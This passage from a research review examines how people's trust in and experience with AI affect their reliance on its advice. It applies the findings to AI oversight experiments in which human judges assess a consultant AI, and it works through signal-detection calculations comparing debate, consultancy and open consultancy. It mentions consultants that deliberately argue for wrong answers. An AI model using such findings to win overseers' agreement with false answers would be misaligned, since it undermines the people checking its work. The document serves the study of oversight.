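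Over-reliance and under-reliance can occur in the same experiment. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game that involved repaying money, and the professionals' pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed.

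One group decided alone, a second received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and showed them its preferences. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, participants picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one.

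That modest influence still changed who the professionals chose. Working alone, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI they no longer did, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. An overseer who rarely follows the AI can still pass on its bias if they follow it at least as often when it is biased.

Gaudeul and colleagues call the low rate of agreement algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The experiment does not quite support that label, because nobody received the same recommendations from a human. The professionals may have been discounting advice in general, as Yaniv's students did. They also had a financial reason to follow the generic AI, which predicted the applicants' results more accurately than the fair one (about 92% against 85%). Following either AI would have earned most participants more than their own choices did.

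### Why the findings differ

Whether people have seen the model make errors explains part of the disagreement. Dietvorst and colleagues showed some participants a series of the model's mistakes alongside the correct answers, whereas Logg and colleagues showed participants no record of past performance. Most oversight experiments start like Logg and colleagues' study, and the judge's trust can then change with feedback. But a judge who has noticed a chatbot's mistakes at home starts the experiment much like the participants who had seen the model's errors.

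People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it would replace. People tend to prefer their own judgment to anyone's advice, so a choice between oneself and an algorithm doesn't separate self-confidence from distrust of machines. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people, without showing any past performance, and varied whether the alternative to the algorithm was the participant's own estimate or another participant's. Appreciation was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants likewise bet on the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's estimate than when it was their own.

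Misplaced self-confidence is a particular problem. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people logical reasoning questions with AI advice, and those who overrated their own performance relied on the AI less than the others. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate. It seemed to help those who had overrated themselves, but those who had underrated themselves then relied on the AI less appropriately. A judge who has not read the story has little to be overconfident about, so this effect should be stronger in oversight experiments that use reasoning problems than in those that hide a text from the judge.

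Real expertise can have a similar effect. In Logg and colleagues' last experiment, national security professionals who made forecasts for work relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Results from lay judges may therefore not apply to the specialists a developer would hire to check a frontier model.

The remaining explanation is the kind of task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, sorts decisions by whether people think AI is more capable than humans and whether they think the decision requires attention to individual circumstances. Where AI seems more capable and individual attention seems unnecessary, people prefer AI by 0.27 standard deviations (Cohen's d). In all other cases they prefer humans, by 0.50 standard deviations on average. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud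 detection as an example where people prefer AI, and therapy and job interviews as examples where they prefer humans.

Most questions in oversight experiments are impersonal and have a right answer, so this account predicts mild appreciation when judges also think the AI is good at the task. This is only a tendency, and a new study could easily find slight aversion. In the supplement to *AI aversion or appreciation?*, the range expected to contain 80% of new results for such tasks is −0.14 to 0.67, after removing eight outliers.

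### Where language models fit

The newest articles in that meta-analysis date from 2022, so its averages describe reactions to robots, statistical models and recommendation systems from before most people had used a chatbot. A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers two decades of experiments on consumers, with 440 effects from 76,142 people. The average effect is an aversion of 0.21, but the aversion has shrunk over time and was close to zero in the most recent years, especially for judgments of how competent the AI is. Effects were also smaller in more realistic studies.

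The first review finds appreciation more pronounced for robots than for software, while the second finds the most negative reactions to robots. This disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on any single factor in either review. A third review, *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), draws on over 119,000 people and finds that acceptance depends on the AI's capability, role, range of expertise and resemblance to a human. All four have changed a great deal with language models.

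The average person probably no longer discounts advice much merely because it came from a language model. The trend in the second meta-analysis suggests this, as does Krügel and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT's moral advice had about the same influence as a moral advisor's. An average effect near zero could still hide large and opposite reactions in different people, and these differences, rather than the average, would disturb a comparison between two groups of judges.

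The same problem arises when researchers replace human judges with models. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, adapted the experiments on algorithm aversion to language models and found that the models' biases were inconsistent. A model judge may therefore also respond to the label on an argument, in a direction that is hard to predict from one set-up to the next.

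### Persuasion without trust

People can distrust an AI and still move as far toward its position as toward a human's. *Dissociated Responses to AI* (Aydin and Malle, 2024) gave people two difficult legal cases, one about parole and one about an insanity plea. Participants rated their support for a decision from 0 to 100, read an argument for or against it, and then rated their support again. The argument had the same text whether it came from a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor".

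In the first study, with 196 people, arguments in favour raised support by 5 to 9 points and arguments against lowered it by 7 to 9. The AI and the human did not differ detectably in how far they shifted support, although the evidence that they were equal was inconclusive for the insanity plea. People still approved less of the AI giving the advice than of the human giving it. On the insanity plea, average approval was 49 out of 100 for the AI and 59 for the human.

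The second study was closer to a debate. Each of 211 people considered one case and heard the AI and the human advisor argue for opposite decisions, with the roles and the order varied. The two advisors were again about equally persuasive. People trusted the AI's competence and reliability slightly less than the human's (3.14 against 3.47 on a scale from 0 to 5) and its integrity and good intentions much less (2.54 against 3.48). Trust barely correlated with change of opinion, with all correlations between −0.10 and 0.03.

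Aydin and Malle suggest that people assess an argument separately from its source, so the same person can show aversion and appreciation at once. If so, a judge who says "I don't trust these systems" may give the same verdict as one who does trust them, as long as the transcript contains a decent argument. The study used two cases chosen to be evenly balanced, the arguments were well made, and nothing depended on the answer. Aydin and Malle expect that a weak argument might hurt an AI more than a human, so the result may not extend to dishonest consultants, who sometimes have only weak arguments.

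### Who is in the participant pool

Attitudes toward AI vary widely even within one sample. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. In the survey, 73% agreed that AI has many potential benefits and 46% agreed that it is more accurate than people, but 43% called it dangerous and 36% called it sinister.

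The same people then did a task in which they had seven or ten seconds to say whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which could be right or wrong, and the participant could switch. Horowitz and Kahn compared how often participants switched with an index of their AI familiarity, experience and knowledge.

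The estimated chance of switching after the AI's recommendation was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a middling background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, automation bias among those who know a little, and more balanced reliance among those who know a lot. If the pattern holds for oversight tasks, judges recruited from the general public would switch more often than those from a computer science department.

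The curve is uncertain at high index scores because few people had them. The average score was 0.23 and the highest was 0.86. The data also don't fully support the labels, because the switching rate combines moves to right and wrong recommendations. A rate of 25% is automation bias only if people were switching to wrong answers they had reason to doubt.

A difference in switching may also reflect responsiveness to advice in general rather than to AI. With other characteristics held constant, women in this study switched about 3.5 percentage points more often than men after an AI's recommendation and 3.4 points more often after a human analyst's. An experimenter who looked only at the AI rounds would wrongly conclude that women were more receptive to AI in particular.

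Attitudes toward AI also differ by country. *AI aversion or appreciation?* reports that aversion is stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use, and appreciation is stronger where unemployment is low. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, told MIT that people who fear being replaced by AI are less likely to embrace it. The country comparisons use national averages, so they may not hold for individuals within a country. They still suggest caution about pooling judges from several countries or comparing studies whose judges come from different countries.

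Personality may add to these differences, including traits that few oversight researchers would think to measure. Shu, Jia and He (2026) report in *Who Listens to AI?* that people with high attachment anxiety, a tendency to worry about whether others will be there for them, may irrationally favour algorithmic advice and adopt wrong suggestions.

### Do attitudes predict what judges do?

One could object that this matters little for oversight, because what people say about AI tells us little about how they will use its advice. Aydin and Malle's near-zero correlations support this objection, as does Kornowicz and Thommes's finding that participants preferred some models to others but relied on them all equally. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who trust AI more are more likely to follow it, but their regressions are less clear. Once they account for background in AI, their measure of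 sentiment toward AI has a negative coefficient in all four regression models, only one of which is significant at the 5% level.

Other results conflict with this. In an experiment on cybersecurity and public health advice, *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice* (Su, 2026) found that trust in the AI's competence, reliability and professionalism best predicted whether people followed its advice. Trust based on warmth predicted this only when the risk was low. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who were more confident in the model than in the human usually bet on the model. But they asked about confidence after the bet, so some participants may have been justifying their choice.

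Much of the conflict disappears if we separate attitudes to AI in general from beliefs about a particular AI's competence at the task. Beliefs about competence predict reliance fairly well in Su's experiment and in Srinivasan and Thomason's, where people rated their trust just before the next decision. Aydin and Malle also measured trust in a specific advisor's competence but found no relation. However, each person in their second study judged only one case, and opinions moved by only a few points, so a weak relation would have been hard to detect. Their participants also had a full argument to assess, so they may have relied less on trust.

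The objection is therefore mostly right about general attitudes. If a survey shows that a country's people are nervous about AI, an experimenter still can't conclude that judges from that country will resist a consultant's argument. The experimenter would learn more about how receptive a group of judges is by showing them the same advice under two labels, as Logg and colleagues did, than by asking whether they find AI sinister.

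## How past dealings with an AI change reliance on it

Suppose the consultant in the lighthouse example argues that the oil ran out, and three judges read its argument. The first has worked through eight stories with this consultant and learned afterwards that it was right about seven. The second has never used this consultant but has asked other chatbots for help every day for three years. The third talks to a companion chatbot most evenings and has grown fond of it. All three may accept the answer more readily than a newcomer would, but their reasons are not equally good. A track record on the same kind of question is good evidence about the consultant, experience with other AIs is weaker evidence, and affection is not evidence. Researchers have mostly studied these histories separately, and they know far more about track records than about the other two.

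### A track record within one session

In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, where trust ratings correlated with switching, participants saw the AI's track record build up over 30 problems. They answered each problem alone and then again after seeing the AI's answer with a confidence score. Laypeople and doctors both earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct final answer. The AI was right on 71% of the problems, and its confidence scores matched its accuracy. Some laypeople instead worked with an overconfident AI that was right on 64%.

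Srinivasan and Thomason found that the doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. The doctors rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% the rest of the time. The laypeople showed the same pattern. Across the three versions of the experiment, over-reliance rose with trust (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78) and under-reliance fell (−0.90 to −0.74).

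People who trust the AI more accept more of both its right and wrong answers, which looks like a lower criterion in signal detection theory. Discrimination may have changed too, but we can't tell from the doctors' figures because the two comparisons divide high from low trust at different points.

Neither the trusting nor the distrustful doctors clearly had the wrong attitude. Working alone, the doctors were right 74% of the time, slightly more often than the AI. If the doctors and the AI made their mistakes independently, the AI was right in fewer than half of their disagreements. Under the same assumption, it was right in just over half of its disagreements with the laypeople, who were right 67% of the time alone. The best policy was to check the AI's confidence score on each problem and switch to its answer when the score was high, rather than rely on a general feeling of trust.

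These correlations don't prove that a good record causes reliance. They pool everyone's answers, so the high-trust moments may come mainly from people who were trusting to begin with. The earlier experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues gives better causal evidence because it randomly assigned who watched the model perform, and those who had watched it were less likely to bet on it. Feedback also teaches people about the task, and a judge who gets better at the questions has less reason to rely on the AI, whatever they think of it.

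### How closely trust follows the record

If trust came mainly from the AI's record, it should be possible to predict a person's trust from the record alone. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways of doing this. One of their rules updates a trust score τ after every problem:

τₜ = r(2aₜ − 1) + (1 − r)τₜ₋₁

Here aₜ is 1 if the AI was right on problem t and 0 if it was wrong, and r sets how much the latest result counts. The score starts at 0 and stays between −1 and 1. With r = 0.3, three right answers in a row raise it to 0.66, and one wrong answer then lowers it to 0.16.

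For people whose data had not been used to make the rule, this score correlated with reported trust at 0.43. The best method, a regression model, reached 0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in trust. None of the methods was good at identifying when trust was very low or very high. Part of the remaining variation probably comes from what people thought of AI before they started.

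Another reason may be that people often don't change their opinion of an AI. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people did ten trials each of grammar, travel planning and questions about images. On every trial, participants saw an AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was correct and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be correct in future. The rating did not change after 67.3% of the trials.

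The researchers compared these reports with those of an ideal learner. Suppose someone begins with the belief p₀ that the AI will be right and holds it as firmly as if they had already seen S answers. After c right answers and f wrong ones, their belief should be

p = (S·p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

Someone who starts at 70% with S = 10 should drop to 7/11, or about 64%, after one wrong answer. On average, participants moved about half as far as this formula implies (a slope of 0.49). Among only the trials on which the number changed, the slope is 0.95, close to the ideal of 1. The average therefore combines many trials with no visible change and fewer with roughly the right change.

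People's beliefs may change even when the number they report doesn't because, as Biswas and colleagues point out, they may round their answers or not bother to move a slider by two points. Still, people whose reports never changed in 30 trials ended with less accurate estimates than the others. They began about 30 percentage points away from the AI's true accuracy and finished just as far away, while the others began about as far off but ended about 21 points away.

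Knowledge of AI, enjoyment of thinking and a general tendency to trust automation did not predict who would fail to update their reports during a task. Updating depended more on the feedback. People were more likely to change their reports when a result differed more from what they expected, and changes were somewhat more common in the first three trials (36% to 37% of reports) than later (29% to 33%).

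In an oversight experiment with feedback, judges who have seen the same record can therefore end the session with quite different opinions of the AI. An experimenter can't assume that thirty rounds of feedback have brought all the judges to the same level of trust.

### Help that depends on trust

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested whether an AI could correct for trust by changing what it shows. This part of the study is closer to an oversight protocol, because the AI gave arguments as well as answers. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write three or four convincing sentences in support of each possible answer, including the wrong ones. They also had it write counter-explanations, which kept the answer but gave one or two reasons it might be wrong.

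When participants saw a supporting explanation only at moments of low trust (4 or below out of 10), their under-reliance at those moments fell by 13% to 31% compared with people who never saw one, and their accuracy rose by 10% to 19%. Showing counter-explanations only at moments of high trust (above 8) reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%. Overall accuracy was highest when participants saw supporting explanations at low trust and counter-explanations at high trust.

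Always showing the explanations worked less well. Supporting explanations on every problem made the doctors less accurate overall than no explanations did. High-trust laypeople also did worse with constant counter-explanations from the overconfident AI than with none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that constant supporting explanations exposed people to many misleading ones, and that people stopped examining counter-explanations closely once they appeared every time.

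Laypeople with high trust in the AI relied on it more appropriately when they had to wait ten seconds before giving their final answer. Telling low-trust participants that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds did not help.

The researchers then replaced the simulated AI with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Thirty people used it with the matched explanations and 30 used it without them. When people had low trust, under-reliance was 44% with the explanations and 65% without. When they had high trust, over-reliance was 42% with the explanations and 56% without. Accuracy at these moments was 68% with the explanations and 58% without.

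The groups were small (20 doctors or 30 laypeople per condition), so the percentages are uncertain. But participants were randomly assigned to conditions, which makes this better evidence than the correlations. The results suggest that an argument's effect on a judge depends on how much the judge trusts the AI when reading it. A supporting argument helped people who would otherwise have dismissed a good answer, but it could mislead people who were already inclined to agree. Judges with different past experiences of an AI could therefore respond differently to the same consultancy transcript.

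### Years of using chatbots

Most people who join an experiment now have already used other AI systems for a long time. Heavy users may be more receptive because chatbots have usually helped them, or less receptive because they have seen them make more mistakes.

Srinivasan and Thomason found that laypeople's reliance on AI barely varied with how often they used it. They divided participants into three groups by frequency of use, the highest being once a week or more. The groups switched to the AI's answer in 41.7% to 43.4% of disagreements, and over-reliance ranged from 27% to 30%. People who regularly used AI to check facts switched slightly less often than those who did so occasionally (42% against 45%). These findings fit the earlier null results on personality that they cite.

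There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, the most frequent category of use, once a week or more, groups people who use a chatbot once a week with people who work with one all day. Second, participants saw a confidence score with every answer and learned the correct answer after every problem. That gave them so much direct evidence about this AI that they had little need to draw on their experience with other AIs. Judges who get no feedback may rely on that experience more.

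Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave participants no such feedback. Their 199 participants answered six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, with help from a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. They could also search the web or ask other AIs, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. People who used chatbots more often trusted them more as a source of information (a correlation of 0.33). A person one standard deviation higher in trust had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer.

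Trust made people less accurate when the chatbot was wrong and more accurate when it was right. The chatbot was right half the time, so the two effects cancelled out, and an experimenter who looked only at overall accuracy would have found no detectable relation between it and trust.

People who trusted the AI more also tended to check less. Most people had a fixed habit that depended little on the question, with 82 looking at an ordinary website for all six questions and 63 for none. Judges in many oversight experiments can't look anything up, so a habit of checking can't protect them.

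This evidence doesn't show that using chatbots makes people rely on them. People who trust chatbots have more reason to use them, so trust may lead to use rather than the reverse. Yazan and colleagues also measured trust after the task, when participants may have been describing how they had just behaved. They left frequency of use out of their models of agreement because it overlapped with trust and knowledge of chatbots.

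The same researchers did include frequency of use in a second experiment, reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). 407 British participants decided whether an imaginary city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood-barrier project. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again. Frequent users trusted the assistant's competence more, and people who trusted its competence more were more likely to end up rejecting the budget. But frequency of use did not itself predict the decision. Multiplying the standardised paths from use to trust (0.25) and from trust to the decision (0.21) gives about 0.05, which is too small to matter much.

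In this experiment, people who rated their own AI literacy higher trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow it. Yazan and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. These people may have overrated their ability to judge the assistant's arguments, or they may have used its advice strategically without thinking highly of it. The budget question had no correct answer, so following the assistant wasn't necessarily a mistake. On the factual questions of the first experiment, people with more chatbot literacy were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

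Neither result shows that experience simply makes people more, or less, receptive. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a moderate background in AI switched most often, which suggests a curved relationship between experience and receptiveness. The survey's index combined use of AI with knowledge of it, but the flood-budget experiment is a reason to measure them separately, because they related differently to trust there. Experimenters who record only "experience with AI" may be averaging over opposing influences.

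### Friendly and personal chatbots

A judge might also believe an AI because they like it. Several experiments test part of this idea by giving people a chatbot that is warm or adapts its answers to them, and seeing whether they accept more of its advice.

In the experiment with factual questions, half the participants had a neutral chatbot, and the other half had one that gave the same information but praised the question, used emojis and cheerfully offered to keep exploring the topic. Yazan and colleagues found that the warm chatbot about doubled the odds that a person would agree with a wrong answer, but did not significantly change how often people were right on those questions. This is possible because there were four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

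The evidence for this effect is not strong. The p-value was 0.03 in an analysis that tested many predictors, and the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.08) when the researchers combined the questions the chatbot got right with those it got wrong.

The larger flood-budget experiment varied whether the assistant was warm or neutral and whether it explained its points through the participant's job and hobbies. All four versions made the same arguments, and neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed decisions. Depending on the version, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget then rejected it. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it then approved it, so second thoughts alone probably don't explain the shift towards the assistant's position.

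Warmth and tailoring did affect participants' confidence in the experts, but in an unexpected way. The plain assistant, which had neither feature, reduced this confidence most. Adding only one feature weakened the effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, while an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that a cool manner may have seemed more competent for a task that called for accuracy. The participants had no personal stake in the decision, and the estimates do not rule out a small effect of warmth on the decision in either direction.

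*Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, measured the weight of advice in an experiment where 108 people judged four moral dilemmas, received a chatbot's advice and could then revise their answers. The chatbot was neutral, expressed sympathy, or spoke as if it and the participant were facing the problem together. The average weight of advice did not differ significantly between the three versions. But participants did not perceive the versions as meaningfully different either, so the experiment provides little evidence about how real warmth would affect reliance. In an exploratory analysis, people with low initial confidence gave more weight to advice from the sympathetic chatbot than from the neutral one.

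That last result so far comes from one subgroup in a small study, but it is worth testing properly because oversight experiments deliberately make judges unsure. It would also fit the result on factual questions, where people had to choose between conflicting sources.

None of these experiments created a relationship. Oleksa says that one online session is too short for an attachment to form, and that the chatbot can only give signals that might later lead to one. Seeing a few emojis from an unfamiliar chatbot may have little in common with confiding in the same companion for months. Researchers need to follow people for longer to study that kind of relationship.

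### Days and weeks of conversation

Longer trials usually assign people at random to different chatbots and ask them to talk to them every day. Most measure loneliness, attachment or well-being. Few measure whether people follow the chatbot's advice, and even fewer include wrong advice.

Google DeepMind's trial, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), is the closest to what oversight researchers need. For five days, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot remembered the earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in, and a third's had no information about them.

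After every session, participants reported how willing they were to take the chatbot's advice. On the first day, both groups with personalised chatbots were less willing than the group with a non-personalised one, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The chatbot with memory had nothing stored yet, so this gap may come from its instructions to personalise. All three groups then became more willing to take the advice, felt closer to the chatbot and saw it as more competent.

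Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so there was no comparison group that answered the same questions without having conversations. Without one, we can't tell whether familiarity increased reliance or the answers drifted for other reasons, such as the change of topic each day. People may also use advice differently from how they say they would.

The trial did include one test of behaviour, after the fifth session. Participants had to think of unusual uses for a household object, with a bonus that supposedly depended in part on the uses being plausible. Some of the AI's suggestions were impossible. People with personalised chatbots accepted no more of these than people with the plain one. Those whose chatbot had a memory accepted more of the plausible suggestions, though this result was exploratory. The researchers gave the test only once, so it can't show whether five days of conversation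 had made anyone less critical.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to change how much it tried to build a relationship with users, for instance by expressing emotion and showing interest in them. About 2,000 British adults then each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

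People who used the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points on a 100-point scale) and saw the AI as more of a friend and less of a tool (by 14 points). They also scored 2.7 points higher on "reliance", but the questionnaire for this combined acting on the AI's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it. The trial did not test whether people could tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice.

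Two other results from this trial make a large effect on oversight seem less likely. People grew attached to the relationship-seeking versions but did not find them any more helpful. Discussing personal matters instead of politics raised the reliance score by 8.6 points, about three times as much as the relationship-seeking behaviour did, and oversight questions are mostly impersonal.

Other trials didn't measure advice-taking. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people either talk to the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. They mainly measured loneliness, social health, how human the chatbot seemed and its effect on other relationships. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) had people talk to ChatGPT daily for 28 days and asked whether they would choose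 an AI or a human in various scenarios. This measures whom people would turn to, but someone may willingly consult a chatbot and still doubt its answer.

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial on emotional dependence and problematic use of a chatbot. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more dependent on it, according to *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026). This is another sign that trust can come before heavy use.

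Fabes and colleagues also note that a chatbot with a memory adapts to its user, which complicates any theory of how reliance develops. By the five-hundredth conversation, the person is using a different system from the one they used in the tenth. If they rely on it more by then, they may have grown attached to it, or it may have become better at helping them. The simple rules for updating on a track record assume that the AI stays the same.

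### Which histories matter for a judge

An AI's track record is the best-supported influence on how receptive people are to it. People accept more of an AI's answers, right and wrong, when they trust it. Randomized experiments have shown that watching a model perform can change people's willingness to use it, and that adjusting the help they get to their level of trust changes how well they use it. Experimenters who give judges feedback should expect the judges' receptiveness to change during the session, by different amounts in different people.

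Evidence on general use indicates that frequent users trust chatbots more. The claim that these users also rely on chatbots more is mostly conjecture, and direct comparisons found little or no difference. A survey question about how often people use AI would therefore probably not identify the most receptive judges. A question about how much they trust the kind of AI used in the experiment, for the kind of task involved, is more likely to identify them.

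The most speculative possibility is that a social bond affects verdicts. Weeks of conversation can produce attachment and slightly higher self-reported reliance, but none of these trials tested whether people accept more false answers because of the bond. The judge in an oversight experiment also usually faces an unfamiliar consultant, so affection for one chatbot would have to carry over to another, on an impersonal question. None of the trials looked for that.

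## When receptiveness can change the result of an experiment

Oversight experiments usually compare protocols, for example by asking whether judges are right more often after a debate than after a consultancy. The judges' receptiveness to AI could affect the outcome in the following way:

1. Judges differ in how receptive they are to AI.
2. A judge's receptiveness affects how accurate their verdicts are.
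3. It affects accuracy by different amounts under different protocols.
4. The judges in experiments differ in receptiveness from the people who will oversee AI in practice.
5. Therefore, the protocol that works best in an experiment may not work best in practice.

Research on attitudes toward AI and past experience with it supports the first two premises, since people who trust an AI more accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. The third premise follows largely from arithmetic, and the fourth is a guess about who the overseers will be. Even if all four are true, the effect may be too small to change which protocol ranks first.

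### What random assignment does and doesn't fix

If a coin toss decides which judges see a debate and which see a consultancy, both groups will contain about the same share of receptive people, so receptiveness can't explain why one group did better. In a randomised comparison like this, receptiveness is not a confounder (a variable that differs between the compared groups and distorts the comparison). The groups may still differ by chance, but significance tests allow for that, as long as the experimenter doesn't treat many verdicts from one judge as if they came from many judges.

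Receptiveness can still be a moderator, a variable that the size of an effect depends on. Suppose debate beats consultancy by ten percentage points among receptive judges and makes no difference among the rest. A study in which 80% of judges are receptive will find an advantage of eight points, and a study in which 20% are receptive will find two. Both results are correct for the people who took part, but a developer can't predict from either one how large the advantage would be among its own staff.

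Without random assignment, receptiveness can also be a confounder. If one paper tests debate on university students and another tests consultancy on crowd workers, the difference in accuracy may come from the participants rather than the method. This can also happen within a study. Recchia and colleagues randomised 106 people and separately recruited ten others to answer the questions without AI. They rightly call comparisons with those ten exploratory.

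An experiment can also change how receptive its participants are. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, consider court judges who see a computer's risk score for some defendants. Earlier work mostly treated a judge's tendency to follow such scores as fixed. Raji and Liu model three ways this tendency could depend on the experiment. It could rise with the share of cases that come with a score, fall as the judge sees more "high risk" warnings than they can act on, or fall as the judge sees errors in the scores.

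For example, suppose that following every score would raise the detention rate by 30 percentage points, and that the share of scores a court judge follows rises linearly from 30% when almost no cases have one to 70% when all do. If every case has a score, the detention rate rises by 21 points. But if the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether each case gets a score, only about half the cases have one. The judge then follows 50% of the scores, and the measured effect is only 15 points. Giving some judges scores in every case and other judges none would avoid this error.

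Raji and Liu simulated such judges using data from a real trial in Wisconsin. Redistributing the scores among judges changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women but very little for white men. Because they assumed how judges respond rather than measuring it, the simulation shows only how large the problem could be.

Oversight experimenters make similar choices, including how often the consultant is wrong. A judge who finds out after each question whether the consultant argued for the right answer, and sees that it argued for the wrong one half the time, will probably become less receptive. If that judge then moves on to open consultancy in the same study, they may reject good answers because of what they learned earlier.

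### A worked example

Suppose three judges are equally good at telling a consultant's right answers from its wrong ones, with d′ = 1, and differ only in their criterion, c. The neutral judge has c = 0, the accepting judge has c = −1, and the sceptical judge has c = +1. If p is the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the right answer, then

accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

where H and F are again the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts.

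| Judge | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting | 93% | 69% | 62% | 87% |
| Neutral | 69% | 31% | 69% | 69% |
| Sceptical | 31% | 7% | 62% | 37% |

The 50% column represents ordinary consultancy, and the 90% column represents open consultancy with a good AI.

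Now suppose that debate gives 66% accuracy whoever the judge is. Ordinary consultancy will then beat debate by three points with neutral judges, but lose by four points with accepting or sceptical ones. In a mixed sample, debate will win if fewer than about 55% of the judges are neutral. Two laboratories could therefore randomise perfectly and still reach opposite conclusions. Compared with open consultancy, debate is 21 points less accurate with accepting judges and 29 points more accurate with sceptical ones.

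These differences between judges are probably larger than most real ones. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study accepted more wrong diagnoses when they trusted the AI highly, and if their discrimination stayed the same, their criterion shifted by about three quarters of a unit. Two judges that far apart, one on each side of neutral, would both score 68% in ordinary consultancy, one percentage point below a neutral judge. In open consultancy they would score 78% and 58%. Realistic differences in receptiveness may therefore barely affect scores in ordinary consultancy but change them substantially in open consultancy.

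The 66% for debate is also an assumption. Signal detection theory predicts 76% accuracy for a judge with d′ = 1 who compares a right argument with a wrong one and picks the more convincing. Debate would then beat ordinary consultancy with all three judges, and receptiveness would affect only the size of its lead. Receptiveness can change the protocols' ranking only if they are fairly close to begin with.

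The example also assumes that judges keep the same criterion however reliable the AI is. Under the rule in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, and with both kinds of mistake equally costly, the best criterion is

c* = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

which is 0 when the AI is right half the time and about −2.2 when it is right 90% of the time. A judge who knew how reliable the AI was and adjusted fully would score 69% in ordinary consultancy and 90% in open consultancy, whatever their initial attitude to AI.

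People probably adjust less than this. *Beyond AI advice* analysed ten datasets in which people made decisions with AI help. People who did worse at the task without AI should have taken more of its advice, but the researchers found no systematic difference in criterion or discrimination between strong and weak performers.

In some experiments, judges have no chance to adjust their receptiveness. To study open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues selected the ordinary consultancies in which the consultant happened to argue for the answer it would have chosen itself, rather than generating new ones. The judges, which were language models, therefore could not have known that these consultants were more reliable.

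### Why deference fails in ordinary consultancy and pays in open consultancy

A judge who always agrees with the consultant is right 50% of the time in ordinary consultancy and perhaps 90% of the time in open consultancy. In open consultancy, a judge with d′ = 1 would reach only 90.1% even with the best possible criterion, so checking the AI's arguments adds almost nothing to blind agreement. Agreeing helps less when the AI is right less often. Kenton and colleagues' consultant chose correctly on 71% of questions with images, and at that rate the accepting judge would beat the neutral one by six points, compared with 18 points at 90%.

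Receptiveness matters most when the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all (d′ = 0). Such a judge scores 50% in ordinary consultancy whatever their criterion. In open consultancy with an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same judge scores anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending only on how often they agree with the AI. If AIs become harder for judges to evaluate as they become more capable, open consultancy will increasingly measure how much judges trust AI.

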